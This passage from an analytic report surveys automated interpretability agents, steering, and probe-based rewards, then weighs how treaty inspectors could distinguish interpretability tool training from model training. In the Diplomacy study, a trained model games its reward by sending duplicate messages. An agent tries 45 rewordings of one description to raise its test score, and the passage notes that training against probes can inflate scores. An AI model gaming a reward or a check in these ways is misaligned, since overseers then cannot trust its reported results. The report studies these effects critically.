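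Using more agents to check the work only partly solves the problem. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that in 2025 the bottleneck moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents' work. The speaker built a system of agents to review it, but warns of hallucinations, such as claims about ablation studies (experiments that remove one component to see what changes) that the code does not support.

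### Finding a feature in an existing dictionary

Some of the best measurements of agents' skill come from experiments in which they don't train anything. For SAEScientist-Bench, Tan and colleagues gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as cats, Portuguese text and descriptions of medical symptoms. For each concept, the agent had to find the feature, out of 131,072, that best represents it in a given layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent could write texts and see which features they activated, or measure how strongly particular features responded. Every agent attempted each task three times. The researchers compared each choice with a reference feature that was either taken from a public list or selected by experts.

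| Measure | Best agent | Score | Reference feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| How prominent the feature is on texts about the concept | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 100 |
| How well it separates those texts from others | Kimi K3 | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| How much it steers the model towards the concept | Grok 4.6 | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of the three | Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents' features separated texts nearly as well as the reference features, with a score of 92.9, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96. They were much worse at steering. On a judge's scale of 0 to 4, Grok's features raised the relevance of the model's output to the concept by about 1.3 points, while the reference features raised it by 2.3. The test's design probably explains part of this gap. The agents could measure activations but could not try steering before they submitted an answer, and some reference features came from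 a public list of steering presets.

Agents also varied in how well they used their own evidence. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 tested a promising candidate on phrases such as "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The candidate activated on those too, so Claude correctly rejected it. But in one of its searches for a Portuguese feature, Claude chose one that it had measured as more active on an English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese equivalent (3.81).

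Scribe has also searched existing dictionaries. Goodfire gave it an autoencoder for Evo 2, a model of DNA, and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. One feature it found, for ribosomal RNA, was already in human researchers' paper on the model. That is a good sign of competence, but Goodfire describes selected examples and doesn't report how often Scribe succeeds.

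### Explaining what a feature means

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system of May 2026 finds and explains features but, again, trains none. One agent runs groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages, through the target model and uses statistical tests to find features more active on one group than on the others. A language model then screens these candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them. The language features it kept were significantly more active on the intended language, and the same method found features for computer code, mathematics and harmful content. Another agent revises the feature descriptions. It tests each description on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, and scores it on seven measures.

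The benefit of revising is less certain than the 79% win rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests, because up to four revisions competed against one original. If four revisions and the original were equally good, a random pick would be a revision 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, a revision won only 63.5% of the time.

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared average scores instead, and found no benefit from using an agent. They gave the agent tools for testing hypotheses and steering the model, and compared its feature descriptions with those from Delphi, a standard program that describes features from examples. They scored the descriptions mainly with guessing tests like Korznikov and colleagues', in which a second language model predicts when the feature is active. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6% and Delphi 83.8%. Human experts averaged 67.6%.

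The experts' low score reflects the test more than their skill. For one feature, Delphi's description was just the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on one part of the test. The human description also mentioned "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%, perhaps because the longer description was harder for the scoring model to apply. The agent adapted to the test, once trying 45 rewordings of a description for a gain of about 2% without investigating the feature further. It rarely used steering, although that could have corrected its descriptions of features that mainly affect the next word.

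The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At those rates, describing every feature in the dictionary that Tan and colleagues used would cost between $51,000 and $223,000. An AI developer could afford that but would have little reason to pay it, because the agent's descriptions score no better than Delphi's.

### Replacing a trained dictionary with a search

HARP raises the question of whether an agent needs a trained dictionary at all. Balasubramanian and Feizi wanted to know if trained tools reveal anything that an agent could not find by searching recorded activations. They built HARP's database of 26 million activations from only about 3,900 documents. The agent, which runs on GPT-4o mini, receives an activation to explain but not the text that produced it. It works as follows:

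1. It retrieves about ten of the most similar stored activations and reads the texts that go with them.
2. It guesses what the texts have in common, such as music.
3. It averages the activations that fit the guess and, if it has suitable counterexamples, subtracts their average. This gives a direction for the concept.
4. It removes that direction from the original activation and searches again. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If music has disappeared from the results, HARP keeps the concept and looks for the next one.

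The first test was to list the main concepts in 200 summaries of congressional bills and 200 Wikipedia passages. The paper reports that HARP covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the content as the trained tools did. The other tests also used Gemma-2-9B-IT or fine-tuned versions of it. The next table compares HARP with Karvonen and colleagues' Activation Oracle and a public sparse autoencoder.

| Test | HARP | Activation Oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
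|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a given concept (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against closely related texts only (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering, on a scale of 0 to 2 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.02 |
| Finding a model's secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Finding the user's gender as the model assumes it | 94% | 91% | 72% |

The paper's abstract lists the secret-word test among HARP's wins, but the oracle did better on it. HARP's steering score was ten times the autoencoder's but still poor. Two of HARP's other advantages may come partly from how the researchers set up the comparison. The first database contained few legal documents, so they added some before the test on bills, but they gave the trained tools no similar help. Easy extension is, however, a fair point in HARP's favor. In the detection tests, HARP used the highest score on any token, while the oracle received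 only an average over the whole text, which can hide a concept that appears briefly. The results show that searching is competitive with these particular tools, but they don't show that training adds nothing.

Balasubramanian and Feizi call HARP "training-free" and put linear probes in the same category. That is accurate for HARP's own probes, but not for a probe that a researcher fits by logistic regression. Their paper uses "training" only for compute-intensive methods, a much narrower meaning than the treaty's definition, so a law would need to define the word.

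A ban on training auxiliary modules would hardly affect HARP, which needs no optimisation after recording its 26 million activations. The recording takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 400 times fewer than training a dictionary of the size HARP was tested against. Yet the AI does more of the research with HARP than with a dictionary, because the agent itself decides which concepts an activation contains. Such a ban would therefore do little to limit AI systems' role in AI research.

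The ban would also hinder safety research less than it might seem, at least for the tasks HARP can do. But HARP only applies linear operations to one layer's activations, so it can't trace a computation through several layers, as a cross-layer transcoder is meant to do. The oracle also did better than HARP at finding the secret word, which is the test most like an audit for something a model is hiding.

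### What accumulates around a frozen assistant

An assistant with fixed weights can still leave notes, code and trained modules for its next session. The evidence that notes help is mixed. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tended to forget early findings during long investigations, and its explanations consistently improved when it could save observations and reread them before writing. On Lange and colleagues' mathematics task, pairs of agents that shared notes progressed faster than pairs that did not, but their best final scores were not significantly different. Notes can also keep an agent attached to its first ideas, as happened with Claude. Lange and colleagues' system can therefore clear its notes at regular intervals and keep only the best program. Goodfire considers the lack of long-term memory a crucial limitation of current agents, and doubts that even a very good file of instructions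 can make up for it.

Code and modules are easier to build on. Claude started its later rounds from designs it had improved in earlier ones. People can add documents to HARP's database, and its instructions for each type of task are short text files. HARP's designers can replace the language model, the database or the tools without changing the rest.

As with the saved toolkit in the fourth case above, whether any of this improves the assistant depends on whether "assistant" means the model alone or the model with its files. One test would be to give the same files to a different model. If it benefited just as much, the improvement would be in the files. Training, by contrast, can change how a model handles tasks that no file mentions.

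However, the accumulated tools can be useful outside interpretability. Lange and colleagues used the same system to improve both autoencoders and the training of a language model. In the language model task, the system's best program raised a Qwen2.5-Math model's accuracy on test problems from 47.8% to 68.0%, mostly by combining known techniques. A company that built such a system for interpretability could use it to develop general-purpose models by giving it a different task.

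So far, the choice of model seems to matter more than the software around it. When an AI reviewer scored papers produced by Lange and colleagues' system, newer models tended to get higher scores, while changing the coding software around the same model made little difference. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between agents' scores on their benchmark and a general index of model capability. HARP is a partial exception because it did well with a small model from 2024, but the researchers did not test how much a stronger model would add. These results give some support to Anthropic's decision to restrict what its newest models may work on, rather than restrict the tools and notes its existing models have built up.

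## Whether the trained tools make AI systems more capable

An agent's skill at training autoencoders matters to AI progress only if the finished modules make some model better at its work. A module could do this by changing a model's activations while the model runs, supplying a signal for training another model, or revealing something that designers use in a later model. In each case, the module adds little if an easier method, such as a better prompt, gives the same gain.

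### Steering and splicing a running model

Steering adds a direction to an activation, while splicing replaces the activation with a module's output. In the earlier training example, the dictionary rebuilt the activation (2, 1) as (2, 0), because its only active feature had the direction (1, 0) and a strength of 2. Suppose a researcher wants to raise that strength to 5. With splicing, the model continues from (5, 0), and the second number is lost. With steering, the code adds 3 × (1, 0) to the original activation, and the model continues from (5, 1). Any gain has to come from the edit, because splicing without one can at best leave the model as it was. McDougall and colleagues found that splicing without an edit made predictions worse.

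The clearest effects of steering are on what a model writes about. *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for steering and found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that this result underrated autoencoders. When they selected and labelled the features with supervision, steering came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, which requires fine-tuning. But neither result concerns problem-solving, and steering a model to write about bridges doesn't make it better at designing them. Stopping a model from refusing requests doesn't add abilities either. Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction mediates refusal, and removing it may be dangerous because it gives users access to abilities the model already has.

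Steering can also change how a model reasons. Adding the vectors from *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) made two reasoning models backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples more often on 50 unfamiliar tasks, and subtracting the vectors made them do so less often. But more backtracking doesn't necessarily mean more right answers. The effect can also depend on the model. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), vectors derived from a base model, which has had only its first, general training, made a reasoning model backtrack but didn't make the base model itself do so.

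*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) measured accuracy on mathematics problems with two Gemma 2 models. Steering Gemma 2 9B with a difference between average activations gave 58.68% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The steered model consistently produced the word "First", and a hand-written prompt worked about as well. Steering with a single well-chosen autoencoder feature did better on nearly every dataset, and showing the model a few worked examples in its prompt did better still.

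A feature that seems to represent reasoning may only represent words that often appear with it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked the features that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these features also became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. In a small test, steering the model with these features hardly changed its benchmark scores.

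Ma and colleagues trace part of the problem to sparsity. In their simplified model, the L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every feature's strength, so one strong signal survives but many weak ones can be eliminated. Suppose the varied part of a line of reasoning has a typical total length of b, and the penalty subtracts b/4 in each direction. If that part is spread over 16 directions, the typical strength in each is b/4, and at most 48% of the squared length survives. If it is spread over 100 directions, the typical strength is b/10, and at most 1.4% survives. A word such as "wait", which recurs in reasoning and has its own direction, is much more likely to survive.

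### A base model steered by a reasoning model

Steering produced much larger gains when a stronger model decided when to apply it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared base models with "thinking" versions, which developers had trained further to reason in writing before they answer. The method works as follows:

1. Train a small sparse autoencoder on the thinking model's activations, averaged over each sentence. It has only 5 to 15 entries, each of which should match one kind of reasoning step, such as checking an earlier result.
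2. For each kind of step, train a vector that makes the base model's next token more like the thinking model's when added to the base model's activations.
3. Run both models on new problems. Where they agree on the next token, leave the base model alone. Where they disagree, use the autoencoder to identify the kind of step from the thinking model's activation, and steer the base model with the matching vector.

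With Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the thinking model. On MATH500, it rose from 61.1% to 81.8%, compared with 95.8% for the thinking model. Across four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, the method closed about 76% of the accuracy gap with the thinking model on average, although it steered only 5–12% of tokens. It closed only about 11% of the gap when the thinking model had learned at least partly by imitating examples of reasoning.

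The vectors matter. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced them with random vectors of the same length, the base model did worse than with no steering. When they kept the trained vectors but chose among them at random, steering closed 20–28% of the gap.

However, the method doesn't produce a better model than the developer already has. The finished thinking model has to run alongside the base model, so the pair takes more compute to run than the thinking model alone. The pair also scored lower than the thinking model in every comparison but one, where it led by less than a point. The base model got the same prompt with and without steering, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap a better prompt would have closed.

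The experiment may be more useful for what it suggests about training. If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to take steps it already knows how to take, developers might find a cheaper way to teach this. Venhoff and colleagues mention that possibility but don't test it.

### Probe scores as rewards and filters

A developer can also use a probe's scores to train a model, which does change the model's weights. Prasad, Watts and colleagues did this at Goodfire to reduce hallucinations, or false claims that a model states as fact (*Features as Rewards*, 2026).

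Reinforcement learning needs a score for each output. A program can easily check whether code runs, but checking the claims in a long answer takes a capable model with web search. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro do this for a set of answers and fitted probes to predict its verdicts from the activations of Gemma 3 12B. They then trained a copy of Gemma, the student, to handle its own errors. When one probe flagged a claim as probably false, the student had to maintain, retract or correct it, and another probe scored the retraction or correction. The reward was that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. During training, the scoring probes used the activations of the original Gemma, whose weights stayed fixed, as it processed the student's text. Training against a probe can make it less reliable, because the model may learn to raise the score without improving what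 the probe is meant to measure.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. The reduction had three sources.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained student made fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| The system put corrections into the answer during writing, and the rest of the answer became more accurate | 35 |
| The student corrected or retracted false claims | 13 |

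Only the first part comes entirely from the change in the weights. The original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when it used the same probes and had corrections inserted as it wrote, so more than half of the benefit was available without any reinforcement learning. The student made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so the student didn't get its result by saying less.

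There is little sign that the student became more capable in general. It scored within a point of the original model on nine of ten standard tests and two points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These tests may not have been very sensitive, since the original model scored 23.3% on MATH in the researchers' set-up, compared with its published score of 83.8%. Gemini provided the training labels and the final verdicts, so a replication with a different judge, preferably by a group that doesn't develop such tools, would make the result more convincing.

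The lower cost may matter more for capabilities than the drop in false claims. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. If probes could score other things that are hard to check, such as whether a research plan is sound, developers could afford reinforcement learning on tasks that are now too expensive to grade. But a probe can only use information that the frozen model already represents, so it is better suited to bringing out what a model knows than to teaching it something new. Prasad and colleagues propose targeting sycophancy and wordiness next, which are closer to style than to skill.

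Developers could also use probe scores to select training data. Running a model takes about a third as much computation as training it on the same text, so filtering with a target as large as the successor would add about a third to the computation needed for training. A target with 1 billion weights would add only about 1% for a successor with 27 billion, so even a small improvement in the data could be worthwhile. But a probe would still have to choose documents better than an ordinary text classifier, and the results on rewards don't show whether it can.

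### Studying a training run with a dictionary

A dictionary can also help by showing developers what is going wrong in training. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied one successful and one failed run in which the model Qwen3-235B-A22B was trained to play Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and betrayal. They sampled 1,800 game records from the two runs.

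Yan and colleagues fed the text of the games to a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and used its Gemma Scope 2 dictionary to see which of about 262,000 features were active. They therefore didn't have to train a dictionary or record Qwen's activations.

One feature tracked whether the model correctly used the command that ends a phase of the game. It began to separate the two runs at step 6 of 25, three steps before their rewards diverged. This could have served as an early warning, but there was only one run of each kind, and the pattern was found afterwards. Counting uses of the command might have shown the same thing. Other features exposed a problem with the reward. The model earned 0.02 points for each message it sent, so it learned to send duplicates. It also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing.

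To test whether the findings were useful, Yan and colleagues added ten of them as hints to the prompt of a Qwen3 model that had not trained on Diplomacy. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, about 14%. The evidence for this gain is weaker than it looks. They report a t-statistic of 2.91, which would be clearly significant, from ten games with the hints and ten without. The reported averages and spreads give that value only with twenty games on each side. With ten, the statistic is about 2.06, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. They also didn't test other hints, so ordinary advice about the game might have helped as much.

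Language models seemed to use these findings more easily than people did. For 90% of the grouped features, a description helped language-model judges tell early games from late ones. When 32 people tried a similar task, one description raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points and another lowered it by 28. The people had only short excerpts and little time, which may explain some of the difference. If the difference persists, more of what dictionaries reveal will reach later models through agents rather than people.

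### The older debate about interpretability and capabilities

Interpretability researchers were already debating these indirect effects in 2023. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) described three ways the field could speed up capabilities. An attempt to make a model more interpretable might also make it more capable, a finding might inspire someone else's design, or better tools might speed up developers' experiments. They knew of no example of the first, but for the second they cited two recent papers that gave work on induction heads as a core motivation. Induction heads are parts of a language model that help it continue repeated patterns. For instance, if a text has mentioned Marie Curie, they help the model predict "Curie" when "Marie" comes up again.

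One design that drew on this work, H3 (December 2022), handles long texts with less computation than attention needs. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treats H3 and a later design called Hyena as a real example of the risk, although its author thought neither would speed up AI much. Chan replied that, as far as he knew, no such claim had led to a real advance in capabilities, especially not one that lasted as models grew.

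Even if the work on induction heads did shape later models, it is weak evidence about the effect of trained modules, because it came before the sparse autoencoders of 2023. A broader claim by Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is also weak evidence about them. He credits sustained study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements to models, but says that this study may have been informal analysis rather than the highly structured kind most prominent in the field.

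The participants mostly agreed that interpretability had done little for capabilities so far, but disagreed about why and whether this would last. Hobbhahn and Chan thought better tools would likely help safety and capabilities in proportion. One contributor to their post wanted researchers to understand language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and expected that level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains. Stephen Casper, another contributor, noted that methods for making models more interpretable usually make them less capable. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that publishing was good for relative progress because so many fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities.

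Hobbhahn and Chan recommended sharing work with high potential to advance AI capabilities only among trusted people at first and publishing the rest widely. They considered probing less risky than more fundamental research because probing usually has no major effect on how people build models.

### How large an effect would matter

The views on classification differ in how large an effect on capabilities would support or undermine them. The object argument for calling these modules tools would be hard to defend if a module, without help from a stronger model, improved a model across a broad range of tasks more than a good prompt did. The purpose argument still holds if capabilities improve somewhat, as long as safety improves more. But if Hobbhahn and Chan are right about proportionality, exempting the most useful safety tools would also exempt the tools with the most potential to speed up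 capabilities.

The view that these runs are AI training does not depend on whether the tools make AI systems more capable, since its limits apply to the run itself. Evidence that interpretability tools have only small effects still weakens the practical case for applying those limits to them, because a strict rule would prevent little harm.

The loop view requires an effect large enough to compound. In the earlier example, each model made work on the next 1.2 times as fast, which cut a 12-month project to 10 months. If interpretability tools speed up only 5% of the project, even finishing that part instantly would save about 0.6 months. To save two months, the tools would have to replace a sixth of the work or produce an insight that speeds up the rest.

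The early warning in the Diplomacy study would save much less than that. Stopping the failed run at step 6 instead of step 9 would have saved 12% of its steps, or 3% of the steps across all runs if one run in four failed this way.

The record so far suggests that a typical probe or dictionary does little for capabilities, but a new architecture could have a far larger effect. Hobbhahn and Chan pointed out that a few findings are likely to account for most of the impact, so a series of harmless publications is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

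### The evidence for each type of module

Of the three tools, probes can improve a model most directly, because a developer can use their scores as rewards. When Goodfire did this, the model's long answers became more accurate, but its mathematics and general knowledge did not clearly improve. The model became more useful to customers, but this is little evidence that it would be better at building its successor.

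The results for sparse autoencoders are more mixed. They can help control what a model writes, and they were part of a method that recovered most of a reasoning model's advantage while that model was running. On mathematics problems, single features did less well than worked examples in a prompt. Ma and colleagues found that steering "reasoning" features made little difference. The negative results of 2025 also suggest that a high-quality dictionary is hard to obtain. Dictionaries may contribute more by helping developers find faults in training, as in the Diplomacy study, but two runs are too few to say how much.

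A transcoder that replaces part of a model can at best preserve the model's performance, and in practice reduces it. Transcoders most plausibly contribute to capabilities through what designers learn from circuit tracing, but that contribution is hard to measure.

Published tests of activation decoders mostly measure how well the decoders read activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' steering changed the word that ended a rhyme, which is again a change of content. A decoder could still contribute indirectly, for example by helping an agent work out why a model fails at a task, and its answers would be easier to act on than a list of features. Relying on those answers would be risky, though, because decoders often invent details.

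## Whether an inspector could tell tool training from model training

A rule can treat a dictionary differently from an ordinary language model only if somebody can tell which one a company has trained. For the deception-probe job, an inspector would want to check that the target's and the assistant's weights are unchanged, that the trained file is a probe or a dictionary, and that its output went only where the company said it would. The inspector could check most of this by examining files. Tracing the output is harder, because people can share a finding in conversation.

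### Comparing the weight files

The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to a 64-character fingerprint. Changing one bit of one weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The inspector takes the target's fingerprint before and after the job. If the two match, no weight in the file has changed. The company doesn't have to hand over the weights, because its staff can run the calculation while the inspector watches.

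A mismatch is weaker evidence than a match, because saving the same weights in a different order or rounding them to fewer digits also changes the fingerprint. The two sides therefore have to agree on a format first. A match doesn't show that the recorded activations came from the fingerprinted file. To test that, the inspector can run a few of the texts through that model and compare the results with the recordings, allowing for small rounding differences.

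The same method works for the assistant, but a research group often uses an assistant that runs on another company's servers. The group doesn't have the weights in that case, so the inspector would need to get the fingerprints from the provider.

An activation decoder passes this test even though training it creates a new general-purpose model. Karvonen and colleagues retrained a copy of Claude Haiku 3.5, so the original's fingerprint would have stayed the same. The open models' original weights also stay intact, and the added LoRA weights can be stored in a separate file. The inspector therefore needs a list of every weight file the job created and has to find out what each one is.

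### Identifying the trained file

File size can mislead an inspector, even though it is the most obvious clue. The figures below come from the modules discussed earlier, except the LoRA figure, which is a rough estimate for a model with 8 billion weights.

| Saved file | Number of weights | What the file contains | Can it produce text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 3,585 | One vector and a constant | No |
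| Dictionary with 16,384 entries | 117 million | Two large matrices and some constants | No |
| LoRA weights of a decoder | About 200 million | Many pairs of thin matrices | Yes, with the original model |
| Dictionary with 1,048,576 entries | 7.5 billion | Two very large matrices and some constants | No |
| Retrained copy of a 9-billion-weight model | 9 billion | Every matrix of a language model | Yes |

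The shapes of a file's matrices are a better guide to whether it can produce text than its size, which doesn't distinguish files that can from files that can't. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, both matrices have one dimension of 3,584, the length of an activation, and the file has no parts for handling a sequence of words. The inspector can also run the module on an activation and check that it returns a list of the right length.

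Two probes can have the same shape but detect different properties. If the company has declared that a probe detects deception, the inspector can test it on labelled lies and honest statements that the company didn't supply. A high score would support the declaration, but it wouldn't reveal what the company plans to do with the probe.

### Reading the code and repeating part of the run

In the training code for the small dictionary, the list of weights the optimizer updates should contain about 117 million weights and none of the target model's 9 billion. The inspector can count them, run the code for a few steps, and check that only the dictionary has changed. This shows what the code does, but the inspector still has to confirm that the company used this code for its actual run.

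An inspector could check what was trained by repeating part of the work. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) describes a scheme in which the owner of the chips declares what they ran and supplies enough information for someone else to reproduce a sample. The paper presents this as one option in a field at an early stage. The scheme would suit dictionaries well. At 4,096 tokens per step, training on 4 billion tokens takes nearly a million steps, so repeating a thousand of them takes about 0.1% of the work. The inspector would load a saved copy of the half-trained dictionary, train it on the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved copy.

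Compute logs are a useful cross-check. By the earlier estimate, running the 9-billion-weight target and training the small dictionary takes 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 80 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Training the target itself on the same text would take about three times as many operations, or about four hours. An 80-minute run therefore fits the declaration, but a four-hour run needs an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, because computing the loss at the target's output can roughly double the work even when the target stays frozen.

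Inspection is simplest when one set of chips runs the target and saves the activations, and another set, which never holds the target, trains the module. The inspector then only has to confirm that no training happened on the first set. This works for probes, dictionaries and transcoders that learn from stored activations, but not for a decoder that starts as a copy of the target, because the chips that train it have to hold that copy.

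### Detecting training from a chip's power use

Several studies from 2026 test whether an outsider can detect training without reading any code. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on language models absent from its training data. Training was most recognisable when the optimizer updated the weights, because the chip's power briefly dips at that point.

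In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. They identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip, and misclassified about 3% of other work as training. The method relies on hardware that protects the readings from tampering. It has no access to weights, data or training settings, which protects trade secrets but means that an inspector can learn from an alarm only that something is being trained.

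An inspector could instead check whether chips are doing only the work their operator declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, proposes recording how chips behave during permitted work and later checking that they stay close to that pattern. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear whether ordinary classifiers would work between rival states, and they expect the recorded patterns to be more robust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested such a monitor on one H200 whose declared work was inference and idling. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within the declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

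These figures hold only if the reference recording is complete and honestly made. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. An inspector would notice that at once, but some other faults in the reference set off no alarm, so Kimpson recommends also testing the monitor on work the inspector knows to be training.

Kimpson's method fits the assistant best, since the chips that serve it should run only inference. It could also cover the machines that record activations. It is less certain how training a small module would register. In Kimpson's experiments and in Gargiulo and Kulp's, the training updated a language model. When a company trains the small dictionary while the target runs on the same chips, about 96% of the operations are inference on the frozen target. Gargiulo and Kulp also found that updating only a small share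 of a model's weights leaves a shorter trace. Training a small module might do the same, but somebody would have to measure it.

A power meter for a whole building is meant to find the dominant job there. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a facility whose chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. Their method detected at least 96% of large, undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It "detects a periodic schedule, not training itself", so other work with a similar rhythm also triggers it. In the simulation, four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs continued in the background whether or not the large run was present. Most interpretability training would also be part of the background.

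The draft treaty would also restrict what chips can do, so inspectors would have less to detect. Scher and colleagues say that under Article VII, the agency could limit how fast groups of chips communicate. Large training runs need a lot of communication between chips, while inference needs little. Training a dictionary that fits on one machine would also need little, so it could continue without anyone having to classify it. A 94-billion-weight transcoder might not fit on one machine. If so, its developers would have to ask for an exception.

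### Evaluators inside the company

People can follow a result through an organisation in a way that sensors and fingerprints can't. Amodei, who committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would examine training pipelines as well as finished models. The Indian Express quotes him as saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

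The terms companies have agreed so far cover much of what an inspector of interpretability work would need. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Four organisations signed agreements with OpenAI on November 16. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering saved models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. He adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, the task that matters most for an exemption.

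Anthropic's main exclusion is that METR's staff don't normally see the architecture of its models, although Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company tries to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. If a circuit-tracing project inspired a new architecture, the evaluators might not be able to see it, even though this is exactly the kind of effect on capabilities that matters under the loop view.

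One of the OpenAI agreements also shows how directly an interpretability tool can affect a training run. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to help monitor and debug training. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main users of the findings, which they will use to make safety improvements. The declared aim is to feed these results back into a general-purpose model, so an inspector wouldn't have to establish that link. The dispute would be over whether the resulting changes made the model safer, more capable or both.

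### Article IX and the people who do the research

Article IX of the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It covers how to check compliance with the restrictions on research, and it relies more on monitoring researchers than on inspecting files. Each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them what is restricted, and punishes violations. The international agency could interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects are "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". The article doesn't mention interpretability, but a group that studies how language models work, using the same chips and code libraries as the models' developers, would be a natural candidate for an auditor.

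Such a group might benefit more from a less noticeable provision, which would require each country to have a secure channel for reporting inadvertent discoveries. If a team tracing circuits found a better way to train language models, it could report the method there. Without that channel, the team might have to choose between publishing something forbidden and hiding it.

Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the weak points of the plan and describes his list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach". His main reason for optimism is that few people are involved. He estimates that the top AI companies have 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff, and that a wider group of relevant people numbers perhaps 100,000. Inspectors could interview that many people to establish what they worked on and who received the results, but would still depend on the definitions in Article VIII to tell benign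 work from restricted work.

### Bans on outcomes and bans on activities

A law can forbid an outcome, such as creating superintelligence, or an activity, such as training above a certain number of operations, and the choice affects every check. A ban on an outcome is closer to what legislators care about. But it may be impossible to establish the outcome until the training is over, so a researcher can't be sure beforehand that the training is legal. An inspector can check an activity before or while it happens, but banning the activity also stops some harmless work.

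To apply a ban on fine-tuning to the retrained copy of Claude Haiku 3.5, an inspector would need to look at the training code. To apply a ban on making more capable models, the inspector would need the comparative tests suggested earlier and an agreed margin for how much better the copy may be. The treaty uses both kinds of rule. Article IV counts operations, while Article VIII covers methods that would make models more capable, so an inspector applying Article VIII has to predict a method's effect.

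American law may also treat limits on chips and limits on research differently. Scher notes that a default ban on research would conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The Atomic Energy Act allows the government to treat some nuclear information as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, but the main case, *United States v. Progressive*, ended in a district court and set no binding precedent. Scher reads the best-known case on publishing encryption code as similarly inconclusive. A rule about which weights a company may update restricts speech less obviously than a rule about what its researchers may study or publish, so it may be easier to defend in court as well as to inspect.

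### Which view is easiest to check

The evidence only partly supports the expected ranking, in which compute is easiest for an inspector to check, purpose is hardest, and the destination of the results is in between. The ranking also omits the object argument, which depends on the form of the trained module.

| What the rule depends on | Main evidence | How hard it is to check |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the module | Fingerprints, the saved file, training code | Easy for probes, dictionaries and transcoders; decoders need capability tests |
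| Size of the run | Power readings, compute logs | Easy for large runs, less so for small runs and suites |
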